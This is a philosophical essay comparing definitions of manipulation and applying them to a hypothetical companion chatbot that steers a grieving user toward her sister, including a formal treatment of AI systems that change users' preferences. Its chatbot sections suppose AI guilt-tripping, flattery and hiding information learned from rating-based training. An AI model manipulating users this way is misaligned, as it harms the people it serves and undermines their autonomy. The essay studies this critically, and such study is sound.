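Under Hanna's condition about means, Al would not count as a manipulator, because he offers evidence, while the son plays on his mother's fears. Renzo's word "interfering" might also exclude Al if Renzo defined it. An objective standard therefore seems to need some restriction on method if it is to count sincere people like the son as manipulators without also counting everyone who makes an honest mistake.

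### Will and self-interest

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed testing an influence by asking whether it is deceptive and whether it is "contrary to the putative will of those subject to it". He understands deception broadly, and one of his examples is the renaming of the American War Department as the Department of Defense. Defence presupposes a threat, so people who go along with the name may also accept without question that somebody is threatening the country.

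Considering the target's will can exclude benign lies from manipulation. Suppose Lena's friends say they are busy on Saturday so that they can surprise her with a birthday party she would love. Noggle counts all lies as manipulation, including this one. Goodin doesn't have to count it, because we can presume that Lena wouldn't object. We have to presume this because asking her would spoil the surprise.

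The question about deception is less helpful. In another case from Gorin's draft, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, making no secret of his aim. She relapses and loses the promotion. He certainly acted contrary to her will, but he did not deceive her, so on Goodin's test he did not manipulate her, which is hard to accept.

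Anne Barnhill appeals to the target's interests. In her 2014 definition, manipulation is "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. The definition doesn't say whose ideals these are. An earlier draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, specified the manipulator's ideals, and Barnhill has since suggested that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Her definition therefore differs clearly from Noggle's only in the clause about self-interest.

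Barnhill reaches the self-interest clause by comparing two cases. Janice's father makes her feel so guilty about worrying her parents that she cancels a trip to Brazil. In an invented scene, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that approving torture and invading Iraq will look tough and win him re-election, and Bush approves them for that reason. Janice feels too much guilt and gives her own interests too little weight, while Bush does the opposite. Janice and Bush both fall short of ideals that the person influencing them accepts, so Noggle has to treat the cases alike. Barnhill thinks only the father manipulates, and the self-interest clause accounts for the difference because excessive guilt usually works against people's interests and excessive self-interest usually doesn't.

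The word "typically" lets the definition cover a nurse who flirts with a stubborn heart patient until he takes his medicine. Taking it is good for him, but letting flirtation settle medical decisions isn't usually in people's interest. The clause about context covers a hypothetical case in which Rove secretly works for the other side. Rove stirs up Bush's rivalry with his opponent because he knows it will put voters off, though that motive normally serves Bush well.

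### Which reasons count

The main objection to accounts based on reasons is that there are several kinds of reason. The Stanford entry mentions objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons, among others, and says that these accounts are difficult to evaluate until their defenders specify which kind they mean.

Suppose Lena is offered a better job in another city. Her sister is about to have an operation and will need weeks of help at home. Lena believes a neighbour will provide it. Her friend Marta, who wants Lena to move, knows the neighbour has backed out. Marta turns the conversation to the salary whenever Lena mentions her sister, and Lena takes the job.

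| Reasons that set the standard | Does Lena fall short of them? | Is Marta manipulating her? |
|---|---|---|
| Prudential: what is best for Lena | No, the job is better for her | No |
| Moral and subjective: what she ought to do if her beliefs are true | No, she believes that her sister has help | No |
| Moral and objective: what she ought to do given the facts | Yes, her sister needs her | Yes |

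(The table assumes that a sister's need outweighs a better salary.)

The subjective reading is the hardest to defend. When the lying Al deceives Bianca about the bomb, she does what her new beliefs support, so he hasn't made her fall short of that standard. A defender could instead judge her by the beliefs she had before Al spoke to her. But then telling her something true and important could also move her away from what her earlier reasons recommended.

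The objective reading gives better verdicts, but people must settle what sisters owe each other before they can agree about Marta. Noggle thought that disagreements like this counted against objective standards. Barnhill's draft suggests they are less of a problem. People often disagree about whether a sad film is manipulative, and Barnhill takes them to be disagreeing about whether the film makes its audience sadder than they ought to be. If that is right, we should expect arguments about manipulation to turn into arguments about what people have reason to feel and do. The objection doesn't refute these accounts, but anyone who uses one of them to accuse a chatbot of manipulation should say which kind of reason the chatbot made the user neglect.

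### Whether an influencer can know the target's ideals

Noggle's objection that an influencer may not know the target's own standard is weaker than it seems. If a driver hits a cyclist she didn't know was in her blind spot, she has still hit him, and we expect her to have looked. Similarly, ignorance of the target's ideals could excuse an influencer who had made a reasonable effort to find out, but it wouldn't change what manipulation is.

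A chatbot can do more than a stranger can to find out what a user wants. After months of conversation, it may have recorded what Lena regrets, whom she admires and how she wants to treat her family. It can also ask her whether she wants to hear about her sister when she sounds lonely. A developer that could have had its model ask, but chose not to, can't claim that nobody could have known the answer. Noggle's objection is therefore much weaker here than in the cases he had in mind in 1996.

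Sunstein (2025) argues in *Evaluating Manipulation* that manipulation replaces the choices of people who probably know most about their own lives with those of outsiders who probably lack critical information. The chatbot is still an outsider in this sense, because its only information about Lena is what she types, mostly in the evening, when she is low.

Asking people what they want can also affect their answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the odds are the same. They also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Lena might well say yes to "Shall I help you stay close to the people who love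 you?" and no to "Shall I keep mentioning your sister?"

Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which can conflict. Lena, for example, wants to be left alone tonight, but she also thinks of herself as a good sister. Even a complete record of her conversations would include both facts but not show which should guide the chatbot.

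### When the influence changes the standard

In the cases so far, other people moved Lena toward or away from her ideals, but months of conversation may change the ideals themselves. Renzo sets such cases aside. He distinguishes confusing someone about what her values require from implanting new values in her, as when commanders brainwash a child soldier. He doubts that the two need the same analysis, though he admits that they can be hard to tell apart. This is a serious problem for a target-centred account, because if the influence has changed Lena's ideals, anyone applying the account has to decide whether to judge the influence by her old ideals or her new ones.

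Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one step at a time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

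Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, which include anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same step can therefore get a different score depending on which state's reward function is used. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

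Here is a small example with invented numbers. Each evening the chatbot either mentions Lena's sister or doesn't. At first Lena is *private* and wants to grieve alone. She scores an evening −3 if the chatbot mentions her sister and +1 if it doesn't. If it does, she is *sociable* the next day. When she is sociable, she scores an evening +4 if the chatbot mentions her sister and 0 if it doesn't. If it doesn't, she is private again the next day.

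Over four evenings, private Lena would score a chatbot that always brought up her sister at −12 and one that never did at +4. Sociable Lena would score them at +16 and 0. The two Lenas rank the chatbots in opposite orders, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, treating "never" as the chatbot's inaction. Mixing the two policies doesn't score higher than the better one in any row.

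| Preferences that count | Always | Never | What the chatbot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has each evening (real-time) | 9 | 4 | Bring up her sister every evening |
| Those she has at the end (final) | 16 | 4 | Bring up her sister every evening |
| Those she had at the start (initial) | −12 | 4 | Leave the subject alone |
| Those she would have had if the chatbot had done nothing (natural shifts) | −12 | 4 | Leave the subject alone |
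| Those she has each evening, with a ban on changing them (constrained) | Banned | 4 | Leave the subject alone |
| Those she has tonight, ignoring the future (myopic) | −3 | 1 | Leave the subject alone |
| One version of her, chosen as correct (privileged) | −12 if private, 16 if sociable | 4 if private, 0 if sociable | Depends on the version |
| All versions, none of which may do worse than under inaction (ParetoUD) | Private Lena does worse | Allowed | Leave the subject alone |

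In the first row, the chatbot accepts one bad evening to get three good ones, for a total of 9 (−3 + 4 + 4 + 4). This wouldn't be worthwhile over only one or two evenings, so whether the system tries to change her can depend on how far ahead it plans.

Relying on the target's final preferences is the most permissive choice, because she will then approve of any influence that wins her over. Carroll and colleagues argue that common ways of training chatbots on human ratings resemble this objective, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Such training could reward flattery or hiding information. The comparison depends on some simplifying assumptions, but it fits what happened when OpenAI gave weight to thumbs-up clicks.

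Giving authority to earlier preferences can lock people into them, although it looks safer. In an example from the same paper, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then encourage those patterns even though he would later have questioned them. The requirement that no version of the person does worse prevents this harm, but it often leaves inaction as the only option. This is a serious drawback for a therapist or a tutor, whose job is partly to change people. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

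Now suppose the chatbot encourages Lena to confide in it instead of in her sister. She dislikes this at first but comes to like it, and every figure in the table stays the same. Many people who were content with the first story will object to this one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and infer that a situation's formal structure may not be enough to identify the right objective.

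The model also needs a definition of inaction, because it defines influence as a departure from how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. In the table, a chatbot that never mentions Lena's sister counts as doing nothing. But without a chatbot, Lena might have phoned her sister within a week because she had nobody else to talk to. In that case, even a chatbot that only listened would have changed what she came to want.

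The model is also limited for target-centred accounts because its reward functions score steps and can't directly express a preference about which preferences to have. Private Lena may hate hearing about her sister and still hope to become someone who enjoys company again. If so, her earlier self partly favours the change, and the −12 misrepresents her preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people evaluate changes in their own preferences might capture autonomy better.

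Kanwal and Tran's later proposal moves in that direction by giving the target's considered approval a role that the eight objectives don't. They want developers to govern how AI systems affect people's preferences as they develop, so that the changes remain coherent, grounded in good evidence, reflectively endorsed and "bounded against manipulation". But the last condition assumes that we can already tell manipulation from acceptable influence, so the proposal can't also define it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) puts the underlying worry more bluntly: if a system's operation shapes what people prefer, satisfying their revealed preferences "shapes people rather than serving them".

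*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. To tell them apart, a developer has to know what caused the change. If Lena now wants more company because she has thought about what her sister means to her, the developer has good reason to let her new preference guide the chatbot. If she wants it because the chatbot kept making her afraid of being alone, the developer has much less reason to do so, even if she is equally sure of what she wants.

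## Views that look at how the influence works

Whether Lena's new wish for company deserves weight depends partly on how she came to have it. Several philosophers likewise define manipulation by how an influence works on its target. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative: that it bypasses the target's reasoning, that the target doesn't notice it, that it puts pressure on the target, or that the influencer doesn't care whether the target sees a reason to go along.

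### Bypassing reason

The most common description of manipulation is that it bypasses or subverts the target's reason. This seems natural because manipulation differs from rational persuasion. If subliminal advertising worked as well as people once feared, a message too brief to notice could send someone out to buy a Coke, and that would clearly be manipulation. The description also suggests what is wrong with manipulation, since people can't examine or reject an influence that never reaches their reasoning.

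On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reason only if it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation, as hypnosis or conditioning supposedly do. Eric Cave also counts appeals to motives that the target isn't conscious of, though he doesn't claim that all manipulation is of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the strict reading excludes all ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya. Her guilt, her friends' disapproval and Irving's sulking affect her choice because she thinks about them. The strict reading would also exempt chatbots almost entirely, since Lena has to read and understand a reply before it can affect her.

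On a loose reading, any influence that isn't rational bypasses reason. This covers Irving's tactics, but also smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview. It would also cover asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of her own behaviour, if the request appealed more to her feelings than to facts. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen gives the example of "Go on, do as you said!", which can be a command, a plea or a taunt. The hearer can often tell which only from the speaker's manner. If everything outside a sentence's literal content bypasses reason, then all talk counts as manipulation.

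One could count some emotional appeals as rational. The appeal to imagination would then be acceptable, but we would still need to determine which other emotional appeals are acceptable, and the definition was supposed to help us do that.

The word "subvert" helps the definition handle bad arguments, but not cases in which the target reasons well. Cohen borrows an example from Gorin in which Jacques believes that life has no meaning without God and that a meaningless life isn't worth continuing. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning worked as well as it ever had. Some readers may say that James used argument to kill Jacques rather than to manipulate him, but anyone who thinks James manipulated him must point to something other than damage to Jacques's reasoning,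 such as James's motive.

Sunstein's compromise is to call an attempt to influence a choice manipulative insofar as it makes too little use of the person's ability to think the matter over. The smile at the clerk no longer counts as manipulation, because the occasion doesn't call for deliberation. But Cohen observes that how much is enough depends on prevailing norms. People know roughly how much argument to expect from a salesman, a doctor or a friend, but they have no comparable expectations yet about a chatbot that someone confides in every evening.

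### Hidden influence and hidden intentions

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online technology in 2019, define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't consciously aware of the influence, and couldn't easily become aware of it if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision. They add that an attempt to manipulate someone succeeds only if that person remains unaware of the influence.

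The best argument for the view that manipulation is hidden influence comes from a critic of that view, the philosopher Michael Klenk. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) considers a target who sees exactly what is going on. If she goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if she goes along unwillingly, the influence looks like coercion. Hidden influence avoids this dilemma because the target neither agrees to it nor gives in to it. The view also fits gaslighting, misdirection and the use of biases that people don't notice in themselves.

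The view's implications for Lena are less clear. Companies publish some of what they train their models to do, so she could find out that her chatbot's developer wants users to rely on other people. She still couldn't tell whether that policy was behind tonight's remark about her sister. The influence is hidden if she has to be able to recognise the policy's effect on a particular conversation, but not if being able to find out about the policy is enough.

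The standard objection is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss. Klenk adds examples from life online. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away angrier at the media and the left. A defender could deny that either woman has been manipulated, but it is harder to deny this of guilt trips, which nearly everyone counts as manipulation.

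Klenk also objects that, on this view, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer notices. Klenk thinks the buyer's noticing should not decide this, since the salesman did the same thing either way. He also thinks the view suggests that a victim who could have noticed is partly to blame. Neither point is very strong. Susser and his co-authors can say that the salesman attempted manipulation and failed, just as a poisoner whose intended victim pours the drink away has attempted murder without committing it. And someone who fails to notice manipulation is no more at fault than someone who fails to notice a pickpocket.

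His practical worry is more serious. If awareness ends manipulation, governments may find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators. A chatbot company could likewise publish a clear notice and leave its chatbot's replies unchanged. Lena might read the notice, remember it every evening, and still phone her sister out of guilt.

Perhaps manipulation requires hiding the intention behind the influence. Radim Bělohrad holds that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". This fits Iago, since Othello hears his remarks but does not suspect their purpose. Gregory Whitfield's definition requires less. The manipulator tries to get someone to want or do something other than what he thinks that person wills, by methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions.

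But when a teenager nags for a new phone, her parents know what she wants, and when boys press a friend to smoke, he knows what they want him to do. Whitfield's deniability helps with sulking, because a sulker can always insist that nothing is the matter. It doesn't help with nagging, which would work just as well if the teenager announced that she would keep asking until her parents gave in. The hidden-intention view also wouldn't count it as manipulation if a chatbot said openly that it wanted Lena to call her sister and then used any amount of guilt to get her to do it.

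### Pressure and weakness

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he takes it because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward and difficult. Faden and her co-authors count such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

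Treating manipulation as a kind of pressure suggests a scale on which rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation falls in between. This view easily accounts for nagging and peer pressure. It can't be a complete theory, because someone can manipulate without applying pressure, for instance by mentioning her preferred option first, knowing that order affects what people choose. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

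Cohen argues that the scale is inaccurate even where there is pressure. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you give him your shoes, while a rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer harder to resist, but only the gang member is coercing you. A defender of the scale could reply that the offer isn't pressure, since you lose nothing by refusing. That reply doesn't apply if a girl tells a boy who is in love with her that she will despise him unless he climbs a fence with a sign warning that trespassers risk arrest. She may well put him under more pressure than the threat of arrest does, although the law is coercive and she isn't.

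Cohen also doubts that the amount of pressure distinguishes manipulation from coercion. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" can be an honest reminder of a choice's consequence, an attempt at manipulation, or a threat, depending on how the two people understand each other.

In an early definition, Joel Rudinow first proposes that someone attempts to manipulate another person if he tries to influence her behaviour "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". He then drops pressure as a separate item because he thinks it is manipulative only when it is aimed at a weakness that the influencer expects will make the target unable to resist. His final definition requires either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. It covers most of Irving's tactics, and it covers the doctor's influence if the doctor is counting on his patient's need for approval.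 Because the weakness need only be "supposed", the attempt counts even if the influencer has misjudged the target.

The definition doesn't explain why deception and playing on a weakness should both count as manipulation, and it leaves unclear what a weakness is. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), point out that the same disposition can be a strength in one setting and a vulnerability in another. For example, a taste for sugar helped our ancestors but harms people who can easily buy sweets.

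One of Cohen's examples makes the difficulty worse. A beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, and asks the father for money in front of his children. The father wouldn't have stopped in the street a minute earlier. Now it feels right to give, because he is already reaching for his money and wants his children to learn that the needy come first. Cohen regards this as manipulation, though the father acts on his own values. If Rudinow answers that the beggar exploited a weakness, the father's embarrassment, then almost any feeling that makes a person easier to influence could count as a weakness.

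Lena's loneliness after the break-up is ordinary. A friend might respond to it by inviting her to dinner, and a company by selling her a subscription. If only the company is manipulating her, the difference must lie in what "playing on" a feeling means, but Rudinow's definition does not include an explanation of that phrase.

### Careless influence

Klenk argues that we should look at what manipulators fail to care about. He arrives at this view by criticising the trickery view, on which a manipulator tries to put the target into a faulty mental state. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes three kinds of case in which the manipulator doesn't seem to want the target to be at fault in any way:

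- *Pressuring.* Mark is a terrible cook. He tells his wife, Carola, to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself.
- *Hijacking.* A politician makes sexist remarks so that his opponents will respond angrily, which puts off undecided voters. The anger is reasonable. Another politician wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about the environment.
- *Paternalising.* The manager of a school cafeteria arranges the food so that students will take the healthier dishes. He wants them to eat well. If they choose for poor reasons, that is a side effect.

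The cafeteria manager is the strongest of Klenk's three examples, at least for readers who agree that rearranging the food is manipulation. Carola's case is weaker because Noggle's later account covers pressure if she gives in against her better judgement. The second politician isn't obviously manipulating anyone, because she can be indifferent to the environment and still be willing to win votes only by showing people good reasons. Klenk himself thinks that someone who cares about the process but not the outcome isn't manipulative.

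Klenk's own definition has two conditions. With some simplification of his wording, it says:

> M aims to manipulate S if and only if (a) M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and (b) M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. The method doesn't have to be an argument. For example, a health department isn't manipulating smokers if it prints a picture of diseased lungs on cigarette packets to help them appreciate the danger. It is manipulating them if it chose the picture only because it did best in trials, and would just as readily have used a meaningless pattern that did equally well.

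Condition (b) concerns the method, so good intentions aren't enough to satisfy it. A parent may know and care about the good reasons her child has to go to bed without caring whether the child sees them. Similarly, Lena's developer may be right that she needs her sister and may sincerely want her to be happy. Its influence was careless if it selected replies by how many users went on to phone a relative, whatever the replies said, but not if it selected them because they helped users think about what those relationships meant to them. This test is easier to apply to a company than one based on what the company believes is right for Lena, since records of how it chose between replies could provide much of the evidence.

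Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something he thinks is false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A manipulator likewise needn't want anyone to reason badly. People can therefore manipulate without a plan, as when they sulk or act charming because they are preoccupied with getting what they want. This lets Klenk count some people as manipulators whom Noggle's earlier account had to excuse, such as the sulking child and Egon.

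*Interpersonal Manipulation* instead says that an influencer avoids manipulation only if (I) he would have chosen another method had this one not revealed reasons to the target, and (II) the method he chose does reveal reasons. The second requirement is too strict, because a teacher who picks a diagram to help her students understand a proof, but confuses them instead, would count as manipulating them. The version with "disregards" is better because, under it, people who try to be clear and fail don't count as manipulators.

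Klenk still needs to separate manipulation from coercion. He says that coercers care about reasons in a way that manipulators don't, because a threat works by giving the victim a good reason to comply. But Mark's threat to hurt himself also gives Carola a reason, and it works because she sees that reason. It is hard to see why Mark is careless if a mugger isn't. If the explanation is that Mark ultimately wants only for Carola to eat, then the mugger is careless too, because he only wants the wallet. This is a serious problem for Klenk because Mark is one of his own examples of manipulation.

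The account seems too broad because it appears to count ordinary kindness as manipulation. Cohen objects to Gorin with the example of a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder at a difficult moment. People usually do this because it is comforting, without considering whether it reveals a reason to feel better, though it may reveal one if it reminds the colleague that she has a friend at work. In another of Cohen's examples, a couple on a bad date exchange sloppy arguments to avoid silence, and each picks up a few poorly supported beliefs. Klenk can exclude this case because neither is trying to change the other's mind.

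He can accept that the pat is manipulation, since he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. He says that lovers manipulate each other legitimately and that parents often manipulate young children. His view is consistent, but it means that someone who calls a chatbot manipulative must still show why the manipulation is wrong.

These conditions also don't establish when someone *has been* manipulated. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separately proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. On this view, technology with no intentions of its own can leave people manipulated. The definition depends heavily on the phrase "in the right way", though. If a thief takes a man's bus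 fare, so the man walks home, an injustice explains why he is walking, but nobody has manipulated him.

### Doing without a definition

Each of these views describes some cases well and fails on others that seem just as clear. Felicia Ackerman concluded in 1995 that no definition would succeed. She argued that "manipulation" is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, interference with rational deliberation and other features, but that none of these is necessary or sufficient.

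Cohen agrees, and supports this with two cases. David hopes to see Dina's friend at a party, and he knows the friend is more likely to come if Dina does. In the first case, Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her about people there who could help her career. In the second, Dina is attracted to David, and he approaches her with the same information. Cohen thinks that David manipulates her only in the second case, although his advice and his motive for giving it are equally good in both. The cases differ in who started the conversation and in what an invitation from David would mean to Dina. Cohen argues that definitions such as Gorin's don't show that these details matter, so we must already have some grasp of manipulation before we can apply them.

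If he is right, it matters whether Lena asks for advice about her sister or the chatbot raises the subject unprompted. It also matters what the chatbot's suggestions have come to mean to her after weeks of confiding in it.

Cohen treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, meaning that it has a set of criteria, none of them necessary, and a case is more typical the more of them it meets. In a later chapter of the same book, Cohen lists ten criteria. The table shows how they apply to Lena's chatbot and to the man who lies to a passerby to avoid a conversation, whom Cohen doesn't consider a manipulator.

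| Criterion | The lie to the passerby | Lena's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | To be left alone | To get her to rely on other people |
| Intensity of intention | Weak | Strong, if it keeps returning to the subject |
| Getting into the target's head | No | Yes, it draws on what she has confided |
| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | No | Possibly, her loneliness |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | No, he reasons normally from a false answer | Only if it relies on something like guilt |
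| Lack of transparency | Yes | Yes, unless she knows about the training |
| Effect on the target | He may miss the market | Depends on whether she welcomes it |
| For the influencer's own sake | Yes | Mostly not |
| Making the target a pawn in a plan | No | To some extent |
| Little expectation of being influenced | Yes, he expects a plain answer | Yes, if she expects only a listener |

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, describes the essence of manipulation as treating people as if they were machines, which he calls "mechanification", and this metaphor connects the criteria. The liar is trying to get rid of the passerby, not operate him like a machine. The chatbot comes closer to mechanification because it uses what it has learned about how Lena reacts, but someone who listens to her answers and changes course in response is treating her less like a machine.

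This account explains why people disagree about cases like Lena's and why small changes can alter the verdict. But it doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so two people could fill in the table identically and still disagree. Cohen thinks we recognise manipulation by perception, as we do other things that no formula captures. That may be true of competent adults judging their friends, but it is little help to a company that must decide in advance which replies to train its model to avoid.

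Cohen also argues, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This shows that no single one of these features makes all manipulation wrong, but every case could still be wrong in some respect, though not always the same one. To rule that out, he needs cases of manipulation with none of these features. The pat on the shoulder would be a good candidate if it were manipulation, but Cohen says it isn't.

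Barnhill, who proposed a definition of manipulation in 2014, now thinks that people working on practical questions should spend less time on definitions. In her chapter in the volume edited by Jongepier and Klenk, she discusses the 2012 Obama campaign, which told potential supporters about his positions on the issues each of them cared about most. If everything it told them was true, whether this was manipulation on Sunstein's definition depends on whether voters who consider only some of a candidate's positions have deliberated enough. Settling that requires deciding what voters ought to know, and Barnhill thinks it is better to start with that question.

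She gives three reasons for not trying to settle which influences are really manipulation. Philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition. People deciding what to do about an influence need to know whether it is objectionable, and they can't tell that from the label. And a precise definition could lead them to ignore objectionable influences that fall outside it. If the definition required manipulation to be hidden, for example, it would exclude an advertisement that openly stirred up racial fear.

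Barnhill recommends identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and then asking whether that feature is a problem. The questions include whether the influence is covert, whether it misleads even if every statement is true, whether it discourages deliberation in a situation that calls for it, and whether the emotions it produces are appropriate, and according to whom. She also recommends looking at how the influence affects whole systems. Fake accounts that make a candidate seem popular can distort an election even if they have little effect on any individual voter.

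This is good advice for people who investigate chatbots, because they can often show, without first deciding what manipulation is, that a reply was misleading or that a company hid its aim. But it could miss harms that come from a combination of features. A chatbot may remember what Lena has told it, raise a subject again, and not mention why its developer trained it to do so. Each of these may be acceptable on its own, but all three together trouble people.

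In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein doubts that any single definition can cover the whole subject and offers two accounts of his own. He also proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation. For that purpose, he thinks an approximate definition is enough, as long as it identifies the forms governments should regulate. One of his examples is a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" without mentioning another $90 in fees. A legislature can require the hotel to show the full price without deciding whether the advertisement is manipulative or only deceptive.

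According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert also denies that we need a definition to answer what she calls "important normative questions about manipulation". In her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes other rights. This easily explains why it is wrong for a swindler to manipulate someone out of her savings, since the savings were hers. Lena would have to say which of her rights the developer had infringed. She might claim a right to decide how the developer uses what she confides, or a right to an honest answer when she asks what it trained the chatbot to do. If the developer respected all her other rights, on Gibert's view it did not wrong her by manipulating her, however many of Cohen's criteria its chatbot met.

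## Whether manipulation needs intent, and whose intent counts in a trained model

Most of the definitions so far require intent, using a word such as "intends", "aims" or "deliberately". This requirement makes little difference in the cases of Iago and a sulking friend, who plainly want something, but it may decide whether Lena's chatbot manipulates her. If the chatbot makes her feel guilty about her sister because of a habit it acquired in training, perhaps nobody intended her to feel guilty.

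### How much a person has to intend

Marcia Baron imagines someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but adds that she didn't mean to and had no idea she was doing it. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that manipulation can't be purely accidental. Jongepier and Klenk, who discuss the example, distinguish two possible requirements. The weak one is that manipulators must be able to form intentions and act on them. The strong one is that they must have an intention with a particular content, such as Noggle's intention to lead someone astray. The oddness of the apology supports only the weak requirement.

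Baron's own view lies between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough that someone aims to get a certain response from another person and is reckless about how they get it. Suppose a man wants his wife to cancel an evening out, so he complains of a headache, mentions money and brings up last Christmas until she does. He never decides to make her feel guilty, but he doesn't care whether he does. Baron can call this manipulation. She adds that a manipulator need not be aware of having the intention.

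Kate Manne illustrates manipulation without awareness with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. In the story, the presents seem to be an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously mean to do that. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but would then have trouble explaining young children, who often seem manipulative before they can form complicated plans.

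Even if Joan would sincerely deny that she wants her relatives to feel guilty, we can test whether she does by considering what she would do if her presents stopped making them feel that way. Suppose her relatives were simply delighted and still never rang. If Joan then took to sighing on the phone, that would be good evidence that she had wanted guilt all along. If she went on happily giving presents, that would be evidence that she hadn't. This test doesn't depend on what Joan says about herself, so we can also try it on machines.

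### Whether a machine can manipulate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases purchases, votes for a candidate or time on the platform. The algorithm could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

One response is that manipulation requires intent, so the algorithm manipulates nobody. Sven Nyholm, in a chapter of the volume edited by Jongepier and Klenk, compares this with the slogan that guns don't kill people. The response is plausible if a fraudster uses a chatbot to write love letters, because the fraudster is the manipulator. It is less plausible if nobody designed the algorithm's tactics, because it implies that nobody manipulated the users, even if they had the same experience as people targeted by a cynical designer.

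The opposite response is that manipulation requires no intent at all. Allen Wood thinks that the institution of advertising can manipulate people, though an institution has no mind. Jessica Pepp and three co-authors show that a definition based only on effects includes too much. In their example, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief, a pointless desire to step around it and a groundless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her.

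Pepp and her co-authors therefore add that a feature or act is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in the relevant way. The mud fails this condition, since its effect on people like Jane doesn't explain why it is on the pavement. But an advertisement appears in someone's Facebook feed partly because it is likely to get a click, and Joan gives extravagant presents partly because they make neglectful relatives feel guilty. By this condition, it matters why Lena's chatbot made the remark about her sister. If training reinforced such remarks because they moved people, the chatbot could be manipulating her. An unusual remark that happened to affect her emotionally would be more like the mud, because its effect wouldn't explain why the chatbot made it.

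We might also say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, much as we say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without meaning that it intends to tell us anything. Pepp and her co-authors point out that talking this way could help us to criticise developers and think about regulation, whether or not it is literally true. But they find it more promising to adopt a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intent, partly because regulators could then avoid making fallible judgements about anyone's mental states. Nyholm prefers to say that technologies can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way, just as a robot can have a facial expression without having a feeling. He regards manipulativeness as a vice, and thinks that no present technology is the kind of agent we can hold responsible for a vice.

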